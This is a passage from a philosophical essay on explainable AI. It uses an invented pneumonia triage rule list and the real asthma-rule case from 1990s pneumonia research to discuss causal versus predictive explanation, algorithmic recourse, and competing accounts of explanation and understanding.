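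Watson and colleagues intend their framework to cover logical, statistical and causal explanations, so a high PS doesn't always indicate a cause. Suppose the nurses also note which patients arrive with an inhaler, and the program ignores this note. If nearly all of these patients have asthma, the PS of having an inhaler for "low" will be close to 1. But giving C an inhaler wouldn't change C's label. One can make the measure causal by choosing a context that includes interventions, such as handing out inhalers at random.

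Their algorithm, LENS, finds properties whose PS reaches a chosen threshold and keeps those the user most prefers, for example those with the fewest conditions. Raising the threshold makes the explanations more reliable, but fewer properties qualify, and together they may cover fewer of the cases with that label. If the probabilities are exact, LENS finds every property that meets these requirements and no others. For D, with a threshold of 1 and a preference for fewer conditions, it would return both "asthma" and "under 65".

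### Where argument and cause agree

When a classifier is a known function with only features and a label, arguments and causes contain much the same information. Liu and Lorini describe both in terms of interventions. One can compute the arguments from the causes and vice versa, so a feature belongs to some smallest sufficient condition exactly when it belongs to some actual cause.

The two differ only in how they group the features. A nurse who understands the function can work out both, which supports the claim that understanding a function provides everything the rival accounts of explanation require.

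But this is true only while the question is about features and labels. The deduction of D's label from D's age is valid and has no redundant premise, yet the age played no part in how the triage program produced the label. A person can discover this by reading the rule list, which shows the order of the rules, but not by knowing only which label goes with each of the eight inputs. The defence of comprehensibility is therefore stronger if people have to comprehend the procedure and not just the function.

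### Whether a classifier has causes at all

In 2022 Buijsman used work by Woodward and by Halpern and Pearl to give a causal account of how to explain machine learning systems, but in 2026 argued that, strictly speaking, such systems contain no causes. This is because researchers define and analyse them as mathematical functions, and because they are software, which many philosophers regard as an abstract specification that different computers can carry out. On this view, C's age doesn't cause the function to give "high", just as 7 doesn't cause 7 + 5 to be 12.

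Buijsman still wants to keep most of Woodward's method. The label depends on the features in that different features would have given a different label. One can also restate the four conditions on interventions without the word "cause". For example, a change to a feature can affect the label only through the function, as condition 3 requires.

The features explain the label and not the other way round, but it is hard to say why, since mathematical equations can be read in both directions. Some philosophers answer that the backward direction is indeterminate, because many different inputs could have produced a different output. Buijsman rejects this answer, partly because methods for finding counterfactual explanations calculate an altered input from a desired output. The triage function is a simpler counterexample. Only one of its inputs gets "high", so if A had got "high", A's record would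 have had to show no asthma, an age of 65 or over and low blood pressure. The label would then determine the record, but it still wouldn't explain it.

Buijsman derives the direction of causation from the order of execution. Any computer that runs the program must read the input before producing the output, and a value in an earlier step can't depend on a value in a later one. The program's specification sets this order, so it doesn't depend on a particular machine. The order also makes it possible to distinguish D's asthma from D's age in the abstract program, which isn't possible with the function alone.

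Erasmus and colleagues assumed that a running program is a physical process. Buijsman agrees that the computer contains causes but thinks people usually want to understand the software. That seems right for questions about how the triage program treats patients in general, but it is less convincing for the question of why "high" appeared on a nurse's screen when C arrived. That was an event, and a keystroke or an electrical signal can cause an event. Buijsman's account of direction also relies on what happens first when a computer runs the program, so it is still similar to the causal account it replaces.

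If the computer works properly, both views give the same answers about which changes to C's record would change the label, but they differ when it malfunctions. Suppose a faulty memory chip turns C's "high" into "low". The specification still assigns "high" to C's record, so it can't explain why the nurse saw "low", and the explanation has to mention the chip.

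## Causes of the outcome being predicted

Even when the computer works perfectly, the causes of its output can differ from the causes of what happens to the patient. If a technician changes patient A's asthma entry from "yes" to "no", the label changes, but A's lungs and risk of death stay the same. Experiments on the program cannot show whether asthma itself makes pneumonia less dangerous. The asthma rule in the triage list comes from a real project in which confusing the two kinds of cause could have killed people.

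### The pneumonia project

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) used the records of 14,199 adults from a database covering 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died.

One program generated a large number of rules, and a second selected a subset whose mistakes were the least serious. The researchers could decide how much worse it was to call a patient who died "low risk" than to call a survivor "high risk". When they counted the first mistake as 30 times worse, the selected rules classified 35% of the test patients as low risk, and 1% of those patients died, which was about the rate the doctors on the project thought acceptable.

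Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that the records covered only hospital patients, so the rules could only predict who would survive with hospital treatment. To use the rules to send people home, the researchers had to assume that patients who rarely died in hospital would not die more often outside it. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) made much the same assumption in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, which compared eight kinds of model on these records. They noted that the ideal data would come from assigning patients to home or hospital at random, which would be unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home.

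This assumption failed for asthma. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the rule-learning system found a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The two earlier papers list asthma among their variables but don't mention this rule. The pattern was real, because doctors usually admitted these patients directly to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana added that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

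Caruana and colleagues don't report death rates for each kind of care, but invented figures show how the pattern can arise. Suppose the patients in each group are otherwise alike.

| | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths in ordinary care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 4% | 30% | 6.6% |
| No asthma | 10% | 3% | 11% | 10.2% |

Patients with asthma die more often than other patients in both kinds of care, but less often overall because most of them get the better kind. A learner given only the overall death rates will predict low risk for patients with asthma. If the hospital then moves all its asthma patients to ordinary care, their death rate will rise from 6.6% to 30%.

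In the invented hospital, having asthma causally improves a patient's chances, because it gets the patient into intensive care. But this effect depends on how doctors respond to asthma, which a triage program is meant to change. The rule therefore holds only as long as nobody uses it to decide who gets intensive care.

Whether such a model is good therefore depends on its use. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the pneumonia model correct for actuarial purposes but in need of repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. The unrepaired model is right for an insurer, who wants to know how many asthma patients will die if doctors keep treating them as usual.

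### What reading the rules contributed

No rule learned from these records could have mentioned intensive care, because the variables covered such things as age, other diseases, laboratory tests and chest X-rays, but not the treatment patients received. People had to supply that cause from what they knew about hospitals.

Being able to read the rule still mattered a great deal. The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But if the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home.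 The project chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

A reader who knew that asthma is a lung disease could spot the problem from a single rule, without comprehending the whole model. Someone who didn't know this could have applied the rule perfectly and seen nothing wrong. The rule-based models that Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues tested had between 90 and 427 rules, with a weighted vote whenever rules disagreed. Nobody could step through one of these models in a reasonable time, so they would fail Lipton's test of simulatability.

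Caruana and colleagues later trained a different kind of readable model on the same patients. It adds up separate contributions from each feature and from a few pairs of features, and displays each one as a graph. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care, but leave this for further investigation.

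Another graph showed a lower risk for patients with no recorded measurement of blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function. Doctors probably don't order this test for people who look healthy, and nobody would conclude that skipping it protects patients. The risk also jumped slightly at about age 67 and again at about 86. The first jump might reflect retirement or a change in health insurance, and the second might reflect differences in how doctors treat very old patients or be an accident of the model. People asked these questions because they could read the graphs, but they couldn't answer them from the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to interpret such models causally because the models are readable.

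The triage list doesn't show which repair to choose, so that choice also requires outside knowledge. Caruana and colleagues suggest either removing the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. For the triage list, the first option means deleting Rule 1. Patient A would then get "high", but patient D, who also has asthma and may also need intensive care, would still get "low" from Rule 3. To protect D, the hospital would have to keep Rule 1 and change its label to "high".

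### Many accurate lists

A second example also shows that an accurate list needn't describe causes. Suppose the hospital records who arrives with an inhaler, and that so far these have been exactly the patients with asthma. A list that begins "if the patient has an inhaler, low risk" and otherwise matches the triage list would give every past patient the same label as the triage list does. Each list is an entirely correct account of its own program, but the two conflict if read as complete accounts of what keeps patients alive. Under the second list, giving C an inhaler would make C safe, while under the first it would make no difference. If intensive care is what saves these patients, both lists also leave out the most important cause.

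Real data allow many such alternatives. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (Mata, Kanamori and Arimura, 2022) extends CORELS to find every rule list whose accuracy is close to the best. On the reoffending data, the extended algorithm found tens of thousands of lists with at most three rules. Some of these may differ only trivially, but it is hard to believe that they all describe what makes people reoffend.

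The pneumonia project found something similar with eight models of different kinds, only one of which used rules. Their error rates in picking out the patients most likely to survive were within one percentage point of one another, though the models used anywhere from 6 to 46 variables. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues estimated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and another model would take at least 27,000 patients, and in one comparison about 2.6 million. Such small differences in accuracy give almost no reason to prefer one model's variables to another's as an account of why people die.

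The models all used cancer, breathing rate, altered mental status, blood urea nitrogen and blood acidity, except those from the rule-based method, which produced several models with different variables. This agreement shows only that the variables are useful for prediction, and a symptom can be as useful as a cause. Altered mental status, for example, may predict death because it is a sign of severe infection.

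The argument from multiplicity has limits too. Two rule lists with different conditions may both be partly right, since people die of pneumonia for more than one reason. The existence of many accurate lists shows that accuracy alone can't identify which ones track causes, but it doesn't show that none of them do.

*Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, by Müller, Toborek and colleagues, applies van Fraassen's constructive empiricism to rules that describe an opaque classifier. On this view, science aims at theories that fit what people can observe, and a scientist with two such theories may reasonably prefer the more useful one. A hospital could try to choose between pneumonia rule lists in the same way, but a list is useful for triage only if its predictions remain accurate after doctors act on them. Doctors could observe whether they do, but the old records don't contain this information.

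### Changing a record and changing a person's circumstances

People also confuse these two kinds of cause when they ask how to get a better decision. In *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023) distinguish two meanings of "counterfactual". In explainable AI, it usually means a slightly altered input that gets a different label. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, it refers to what would have happened if someone had acted differently, including any further effects of the action.

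Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) apply this distinction to recourse, meaning what a person can do to reverse an unfavourable decision. They argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* that the closest altered input shows people what would need to be different, but not which actions would bring about those changes. They propose finding the least demanding actions that would lead to a favourable decision, taking all their consequences into account.

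Suppose a lender approves applicants who earn at least 40,000 a year and have savings of at least 10,000, and refuses everyone else. One applicant earns 36,000 and has savings of 8,800. Suppose also that the applicant saves 30% of any extra income, so that for this person

savings = 0.3 × income − 2,000.

| | Income | Savings | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 36,000 | 8,800 | refuse |
| Edit the income entry | 40,000 | 8,800 | refuse |
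| Edit the savings entry | 36,000 | 10,000 | refuse |
| Edit both entries | 40,000 | 10,000 | approve |
| Get a raise of 4,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | approve |

A raise alone would be enough, because it would also increase the applicant's savings. A gift of 1,200 from a relative would bring the savings up to 10,000 but leave the income at 36,000, so it wouldn't suffice. The only contrastive explanation contains both features, so the applicant might wrongly think that two separate changes are necessary.

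The lender's rule is the same in every row. The extra information is in the equation for savings, which describes the applicant's life and is not part of the classifier. If the applicant spends the raise on a car, the advice will fail. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations.

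A better decision may also not improve the outcome. C would get "low" if C had asthma, but no doctor would recommend acquiring it. A drug that raises blood pressure would change C's label once a nurse updated the record. The drug would be more likely to make C safer if the low blood pressure was itself doing harm than if it was mainly a sign of a spreading infection.

### Learning rules that track causes

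Some researchers have tried to build causal assumptions into rule learning. Wang and Rudin (2022), in *Causal Rule Sets for Identifying Subgroups with Enhanced Treatment Effects*, look for a few short rules that describe people whom a treatment helps more than average. For a person with features *x*, the average effect of the treatment is

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | x],

where Y(1) is the outcome with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method compares people who got the treatment with similar people who didn't.

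In the invented pneumonia figures, intensive care lowers the death rate by 26 percentage points for patients with asthma and by 8 for the rest. If the records included a column for intensive care, a causal rule set could identify asthma patients as the ones who benefit most. A hospital that followed this rule would do the opposite of what Rule 1 suggests, although both rules would come from records of the same patients.

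The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded features, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how well they would have done with or without it. This is a strong assumption, and it fails if doctors send some patients to intensive care because they look very ill in ways that the record doesn't show. Wang and Rudin found that their search could recover the true group in simulations, where they knew which group it was. Even then, the rules identify who benefits but not necessarily why. For example, if all asthma patients and no one else carry inhalers, the rule "has an inhaler" picks out the same group as "has asthma".

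In *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines*, Godon, Bauvin and colleagues (2023) try to identify the causes of the outcome itself. A set covering machine is an older method that builds a classifier by joining yes-or-no conditions with "and" or with "or". The new version needs data from several environments, such as hospitals with different practices. If a set of conditions contains all the direct causes of death, patients who match on those conditions should die at the same rate in every hospital. An association that depends on local practices will usually vary between hospitals.

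Suppose one hospital sends most asthma patients to intensive care and another sends none. With the invented figures, 6.6% of asthma patients die in the first and 30% in the second, so asthma alone fails the test of stability. Godon and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the method finds the direct causes without an exponential search, and experiments supported this. But the approach usually assumes that the environment affects the outcome only through recorded variables, which is false if the hospitals treat patients differently and nobody records the treatment. If every hospital sends asthma patients to intensive care, the misleading rule will also look stable.

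Both methods can produce better evidence about causes than an ordinary rule learner, but only for people who already know enough to defend the assumptions. Some philosophers of medicine would ask for more than data. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's view that a causal claim in medicine needs evidence both that the supposed cause changes the probability of the effect and that a mechanism connects them. The asthma rule came with only the first kind of evidence. The mechanism is intensive care, and anyone who learns this will read the rule differently.

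### Whether explaining a decision requires explaining the outcome

Because rules so often leave out the causes of the outcome, one could conclude that they don't explain anything. Durán comes close to this view in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), which is about medical systems. Durán wants scientific explanations of AI to specify the explanandum, the explanans and the relation between them, and objects that people have long mistaken classifications for explanations. A doctor can use C's high-risk classification to predict what may happen, but not to explain why C is in danger.

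Boge (2025), in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, thinks that what an explanation must supply depends on why people want it. The immediate aim may always be to explain some aspect of a model, but the ultimate aim varies. In an informal poll that Boge cites, people at a conference imagined that they had cancer and chose between a human surgeon with a 15% death rate and a robot with a 2% death rate that nobody understands. All but one chose the human. Explaining how the robot works could help patients accept the safer option, and the ultimate aim would then be to save lives. In law, the ultimate aim may be to establish who is responsible for a decision. Boge argues that understanding the phenomenon the model is about is the ultimate aim only in science.

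Explaining a model can be a step towards that understanding. Boge suggests that scientists may learn something when a model turns out to rely on a feature they hadn't thought relevant. The asthma rule, for example, led people to notice how much intensive care was helping. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, argues that a neural network lets people understand why something happens in the world only if it contains an explanation, and that scientists typically don't know whether it does. They can at least check a rule list by reading it, and anyone who reads the triage list can see that it doesn't mention treatment.

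Others hold that people affected by a decision ask only about the system, and Rudin uses "explanation" in the same limited sense. Boge and Mosig, in *Put it to the Test*, call this the narrow view of explainable AI, in contrast to a broad view that includes other things to do with a model and its outputs. The narrow view has a good argument in its favor. If a lender refuses everyone born in March, an applicant born in March is entitled to know that, even though birth month has nothing to do with who repays loans. If every explanation had to cite real causes of default, nobody could explain a bad classifier's decisions, which are often the ones that most need explaining.

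That seems right when the question is why the program returned its label. But people who receive a decision often have other questions that an accurate account of the program does not answer. The refused applicant may want to know what to do next, and A may want to know whether it is safe to go home.

According to Mattioli and Pelillo, the philosopher Alex London thinks medicine should put accuracy before explanation, because doctors often rely successfully on treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Critics, including Boge and Mosig, reply that accuracy isn't enough and that explanations in medicine should involve testable causal hypotheses. The pneumonia case partly supports the critics. Researchers tested their models on 4,352 patients they had kept out of training, but doctors had treated these patients in the same way as the others. Even high accuracy on this test couldn't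 show what would happen if treatment changed.

London could answer that the hospital needed a better test rather than an explanation. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues had suggested a randomized trial in which only some doctors would see a model's predictions, so that researchers could compare the two groups' patient outcomes. A large enough trial might have exposed the problem with the asthma rule even if no one knew about the role of intensive care, but only after doctors had sent some patients with asthma home.

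## Explanation, understanding and the person who asks

An accurate account of a classifier can fail people by leaving out what they wanted to know, such as whether it is safe to go home, or by being too hard for them to follow. Researchers who equate explanation with comprehensibility count the second as a failure to explain. Some philosophers think these researchers have confused explaining something with getting someone to understand it.

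### Whether complexity can ruin an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that even the largest neural network is explainable. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. On each of four well-known accounts, what makes something an explanation is the way the explanans is connected to the explanandum.
2. Making an explanation more complex doesn't change this connection.
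3. All four accounts apply to neural networks.
4. So a network's outputs have explanations, however complex the network is.
5. Understanding requires an explanation, but it also depends on the person, and complexity can get in the person's way.
6. So complexity threatens understanding and not explanation.

Three of the accounts are Hempel's deductive model, his statistical model, and Salmon's tracing of causal processes. The fourth is the "new mechanist" account, on which people explain a phenomenon by showing how entities and their activities regularly produce it. For example, an explanation of how cells make proteins describes how messenger RNA binds to a ribosome and the steps that follow.

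Step 2 is easiest to see for deductions. Suppose a conclusion x follows from a law L and particular conditions E. If the laws L₁, …, Lₙ together imply L, then x also follows from L₁, …, Lₙ and E. In Erasmus and colleagues' example, a steel ball bearing moves across a table because someone brought a magnet near it. A physicist could replace the simple law that magnets attract metals such as steel with detailed laws about forces and motion, and add the friction of the table. The explanation would be harder to follow but would still be a deduction from laws. Similarly, a mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

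The step is less secure for statistical explanations. A newly discovered fact may lower the probability of the outcome, and Hempel thought that an explanation must make the outcome highly probable. Erasmus and colleagues reply that the explanation is then less successful but still of the same kind. Hempel wouldn't have accepted that reply. The disagreement matters little for the triage program, because its labels follow from its rules with certainty.

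Their main example is a neural network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess breast density from mammograms, because dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The researchers trained the 18-layer network on 41,479 images and tested it on 8,977. In the test it agreed with experts 77% of the time on four categories of density, and 87% on whether the tissue was dense. In clinical use these figures were 90% and 94%.

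Erasmus and colleagues would explain one label deductively by listing the numbers that represent the image, every weight in the network, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. The label follows from these. They would explain it mechanistically by describing the network's nodes and the signals between them. They could also describe the electrical circuits, but see no need to unless the label turns out to depend on something at that level.

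A radiologist could do little with such a list of weights. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may cover fewer cases, approximate the old one, or restate it exactly in a more familiar form. For example, an image that highlights the pixels that most affected one mammogram's label covers a single case and is only approximate. Researchers can also train a decision tree to imitate the whole network, but a tree that closely imitates a useful network tends to be very large.

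Even an exact restatement may not help, because people can understand a sentence in one language and not its translation in another.

### A list of 10,000 rules

A very long rule list is a better test of this view than a neural network, because people think of rules as readable. Suppose the hospital replaces the triage list with one of 10,000 rules, and the first rule that fits a certain patient is Rule 7,312, which returns "high". To deduce the label, we need 7,311 premises that the earlier rules do not fit, one premise that Rule 7,312 does, and the general statement that the program returns the label of the first rule that fits. The premises are true and the label follows from them, so this deduction meets Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions as well as the one for patient C does. A person who spent three seconds on each rule would need about six hours to check it.

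Erasmus and colleagues would say that this patient's label is no less explainable than C's. Those who equate explanation with comprehensibility would have to say that it has no explanation, or at least none until someone finds a shorter one. But a patient whose record fits Rule 1 of the long list is a problem for their view. One sentence explains how the program reached that patient's label without using the other 9,999 rules, even though nobody comprehends the whole list. The other rules matter only if someone also asks what would have changed the label.

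The hospital could help the patient who got "high" from Rule 7,312 by computing a smallest sufficient condition. If three features guarantee "high" whatever else is in the record, a nurse can understand the label without understanding the list. This is an interpretation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense, and it is exact, unlike a highlighted mammogram. But the nurse has to rely on the computer's result, because checking by hand that the three features are enough could mean going through thousands of rules.

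Length alone doesn't make a list hard to understand. Suppose a programmer splits Rule 1 of the triage list into thousands of rules, one for each date of birth, such as "if the patient has asthma and was born on 1 January 1940, low risk". A nurse would see the pattern after a few lines. Yet each new rule gives a worse explanation than the original, because the date of birth is irrelevant. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a similar case, hexed salt, and hold that an explanation with an irrelevant premise added is worse but still an explanation.

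The other extreme is a list with no pattern. Thirteen yes-or-no features give 2¹³ = 8,192 possible inputs, so a list of 8,192 rules could give each input a label chosen by coin toss. A nurse could learn nothing about one patient's label from the others, and the list could be shortened only where neighbouring inputs happened to get the same label.

### Whether the four accounts apply

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez replies to Erasmus and colleagues that their thesis is either trivial or false. The thesis is trivial if "explanation" means whatever states or causes produced the output, whether or not anyone knows them. If "explanation" means a true description that someone can always give, Páez argues that the thesis is false because nobody can give one for a deep neural network.

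One of Páez's reasons is that many different settings of the weights could produce equally accurate networks, and that nobody can verify which weights the hidden layers use. This seems to confuse working out a network's weights from its behaviour, which may be impossible, with reading them from a file, which the network's owner can do. By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write that researchers know all the weights exactly and can repeat any calculation, yet still don't understand the network, which fits the view that understanding is what is missing.

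Páez's other objections are stronger. Hempel denied that a summary of finitely many particular facts could be a law, and a list of weights looks like such a summary. When Erasmus and colleagues use the statistical account, they explain why the mammogram network is usually accurate, not why it gave a particular image its label. Páez points out that a reliable cat detector's high success rate doesn't explain how it recognised a particular cat. Like Buijsman, Páez also thinks that the network is mathematical, so its signals are "causal" only by analogy.

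However, these objections mostly don't apply to the 10,000-rule list. Its rules accurately describe what the program does, each rule covers any number of patients, and the label follows from them. Any flaw in the six-hour deduction must therefore be something other than a lack of truth or generality.

### Aiming at understanding instead

Páez would stop trying to define "explanation" for machine learning and aim for understanding instead. On this view, people understand a system if they can use what they know about it, for instance to work out what would have happened under different conditions, to repair the system or to exploit it. Researchers can test this by watching what people do. In one experiment Páez describes, rules helped people identify the factor that had determined a system's advice, but didn't help them predict its advice in new situations.

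Páez's earlier paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, gives further reasons for the change. Physics students are supposed to learn the best explanations physicists have, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a classifier to become a computer scientist. Different people therefore need different kinds of help. Understanding also doesn't require complete truth. Scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are false in some respects, so a simple model may help people understand a network without being entirely faithful to it.

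The two sides disagree sharply over the word "explanation", but both think that researchers who ask for explainable AI mostly want understanding. Páez accepts that people can understand something without having an explanation of it, which Erasmus and colleagues deny. This disagreement matters for an opaque network that people know only through a simplified imitation, but much less for the triage list, because a nurse who understands the list can also deduce its labels.

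### Counting principles

Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts what Erasmus and colleagues say about their four accounts but notes that they omit Kitcher's. On Kitcher's unification account, a set of arguments explains more if it derives a wide range of conclusions from a few strict patterns, so complexity counts directly against an explanation. Prasetya argues that the mammogram network does badly on this account because it needs an enormous number of weights and deals only with images of breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that the right question is in what sense AI systems are explainable.

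This reply is useful because it treats complexity as more than a problem for readers. The birth-date rules all follow from one simple rule, whereas the coin-toss list can't be derived from anything much shorter. Someone who accepts the unification account can therefore say that the coin-toss list explains less, whether or not anyone finds it hard to read. Prasetya describes the benefit of organising beliefs efficiently as an objective kind of understanding.

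But the result depends on how one counts patterns. Prasetya treats each weight as a separate premise of the pattern. One could instead say the network repeats a single pattern (multiply the inputs by weights, add them up, pass on the result) and the weights only fill in its blanks. Any rule list, even one with 10,000 rules, fits a single pattern in the same way. Kitcher admitted that there may be no definite way to weigh the number of patterns against their strictness and range. And if a narrow range counts against the mammogram network, it also counts against the triage list, which covers only pneumonia patients at one hospital. So the unification account gives little reason to think that short lists explain their labels and long ones don't.

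### Explanations that people can grasp

Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes a position between these views. An explanation must be grounded in facts, but people must also be able to grasp it, at least in principle or after suitable training. A complete history of a network's output, including all the training data and every training step, would contain plenty of facts, but Räz denies that it would be an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. The two requirements often conflict, since making an account easier to grasp usually means leaving out or distorting some facts.

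Räz holds that in science, experts decide by consensus what counts as graspable, though they can be wrong. This makes explanation less subjective than letting each person decide, but it leaves a problem for patients and other non-experts. A simplified explanation may mislead them if nobody tells them what it leaves out, and telling them may overwhelm them. An expert could guide each person through how the simplified explanation differs from the full one, but this would take much more work than giving everyone the same simplified version.

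Räz's chapter also distinguishes what people want explained from what an answer may use. A patient may ask only about a label and have no interest in the classifier itself. Räz argues that information about the classifier or its training may still be useful to the patient, because a good answer about the label may depend on it.

Some answers are mathematical. A list of 8,192 rules can represent any function of 13 yes-or-no features, because it can give each possible input its own rule. This proof explains how such a list could have fitted whatever pattern the hospital's records contained, but not how training produced the list. Räz calls similar results about neural networks "how-possibly" explanations.

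Räz agrees on one point with those who think comprehensibility is enough: anyone who has grasped a whole decision function needs no separate contrastive explanations. These become useful when the function is too complex to grasp.

### Three questions about patient A

Bas van Fraassen made the person who asks part of the theory of explanation. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* sets out the parts of such a question:

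- the topic Pₖ, which is the fact that someone asks about;
- the contrast class X, which contains the alternatives the person has in mind;
- the relevance relation R, which is the kind of connection an answer must have to the topic and its alternatives.

An answer has the form "Pₖ, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". In a good answer, Pₖ and A must be true and the alternatives false. A must also favour Pₖ over the alternatives and compare well with other possible answers. In van Fraassen's example, someone asks why an electrical conductor is warped. The person may be comparing it with a straight conductor or with its earlier shape, and may want to know what caused the warping or what function the shape serves.

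The same thing happens with patient A. Suppose A's record didn't mention asthma yesterday, so the program returned "high", and a nurse added the missing entry overnight. Suppose also that another hospital uses the triage list without Rule 1. Three people could then ask about the same fact, that this program returned "low" for A today.

| Question | Alternative | What is relevant | Correct answer |
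|---|---|---|---|
| Why did A get "low" and not "high"? | A gets "high" | features that make a difference to the label | A's record shows asthma |
| Why did A get "low" today and not yesterday? | A got "low" yesterday | events since yesterday | a nurse added the asthma entry |
| Why did A get "low" here and not at the other hospital? | A gets "low" at the other hospital | differences between the two programs | this hospital's list contains Rule 1 |

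Each question needs its own answer. The asthma entry can't explain why the two hospitals differ, because the other program would return "high" for the same record. Nor can Rule 1 explain what changed overnight, since it was already in the list yesterday. A nurse who comprehends the triage list can explain why A got "low" and not "high", but has to find out about the edited record or the other hospital's list to answer the other questions.

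Räz warns that a narrow contrast can exclude what most needs explaining. Someone who asks only which features would have to change takes the classifier for granted, when the better question may be whether to use a different one. Räz also thinks that some good requests for explanation have no contrast. If a function is simple enough, describing it is a full answer to "Why did A get this label?"

This makes explanation depend on people's interests only in a limited way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that choosing a topic and a contrast only specifies more exactly what someone wants explained, which Hempel could accept. Traditional accounts would face a problem only if the same fully specified question had different correct answers for different people. That doesn't happen with patient A, because once people's interests have determined which question they ask, the record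 and the programs determine the answer.

The two nurses who disagree about patient D could both be right if one is asking which step of the program returned "low" and the other is asking why D didn't get "high".

### Explaining something to someone

Peter Achinstein, in *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), starts from the act of explaining. Roughly, a speaker explains something by saying something intended to make it understandable to an audience. Achinstein distinguishes a good explanation from a correct one, because what the speaker says can be true without helping the audience. "Rule 1 applied" may be a good explanation of A's label for a nurse who knows the list but useless for A's family.

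Henk de Regt connects understanding with the audience. By his definition, which Erasmus and colleagues quote, scientists understand a phenomenon only if they have an explanation of it that is consistent, fits the observations and uses an intelligible theory. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. By analogy, the triage list is intelligible to a nurse who can see at a glance that asthma always leads to "low". Nobody could see such a pattern in the coin-toss list, even if they could look up any patient's label in a few seconds.

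What people find intelligible also changes over time. Páez cites de Regt's observation that seventeenth-century scientists generally found a theory of mechanics intelligible only if bodies acted on one another by contact. After Newton's theory of gravitation succeeded, action at a distance became the model of intelligibility. The standard of comprehensibility for rule lists could likewise shift as people become used to them.

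### Satisfying stories

The main worry about all these views is that a false story might count as an explanation if it satisfied the person who asked. Suppose a nurse asks why A got "low", and a doctor replies that the program has learned that people with asthma take better care of their lungs. The nurse may find this convincing and easy to remember, but the program contains no information about how people care for their lungs.

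Van Fraassen's conditions exclude this answer because it is false, and Achinstein would call it incorrect. But requiring truth may not be enough. Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen places no restriction on the relevance relation, so someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and explain the time of a person's death by the true positions of the planets. Van Fraassen can reply that current science recognises no such relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his theory then gives little guidance when scientists agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something.

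This objection is less serious for a classifier, because people can test which facts are relevant to its labels. C's arrival on a Tuesday made no difference to its label, even if someone finds it a satisfying answer.

What satisfies people isn't arbitrary either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from Lien and Cheng (2000) that, when an effect has a single candidate cause, people prefer to describe the cause at the level that maximises

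Δp = Pr(effect | cause) − Pr(effect | no cause).

If the eight triage inputs are equally likely, all inputs with asthma get "low" and three quarters of the others do, so Δp for asthma is 1/4. Δp for arriving on a Tuesday is 0. People who choose explanations by Δp will often reject irrelevant ones, though a high Δp doesn't prove that something is a cause.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi guard against "just-so stories" by requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have neural networks in mind, but the distinction also matters for rules. The doctor could use the points score, which gives the same labels as the triage list, to tell the nurse that A got one point for age, one for low blood pressure and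 minus one for asthma, which is too few for "high". This explanation would predict every patient's label correctly, but it misdescribes the steps the program took. The program found asthma, applied Rule 1 and stopped.

Páez accepts models that are only "true enough" and relies on people's success in using them. A test in which people only give labels, such as the usual test of comprehensibility, would not expose the points story as false. But Páez also counts the ability to repair a system as a sign of understanding, and a technician who tried to delete the point subtracted for asthma would soon discover that the program has no points.

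### A reasonable stipulation for one purpose

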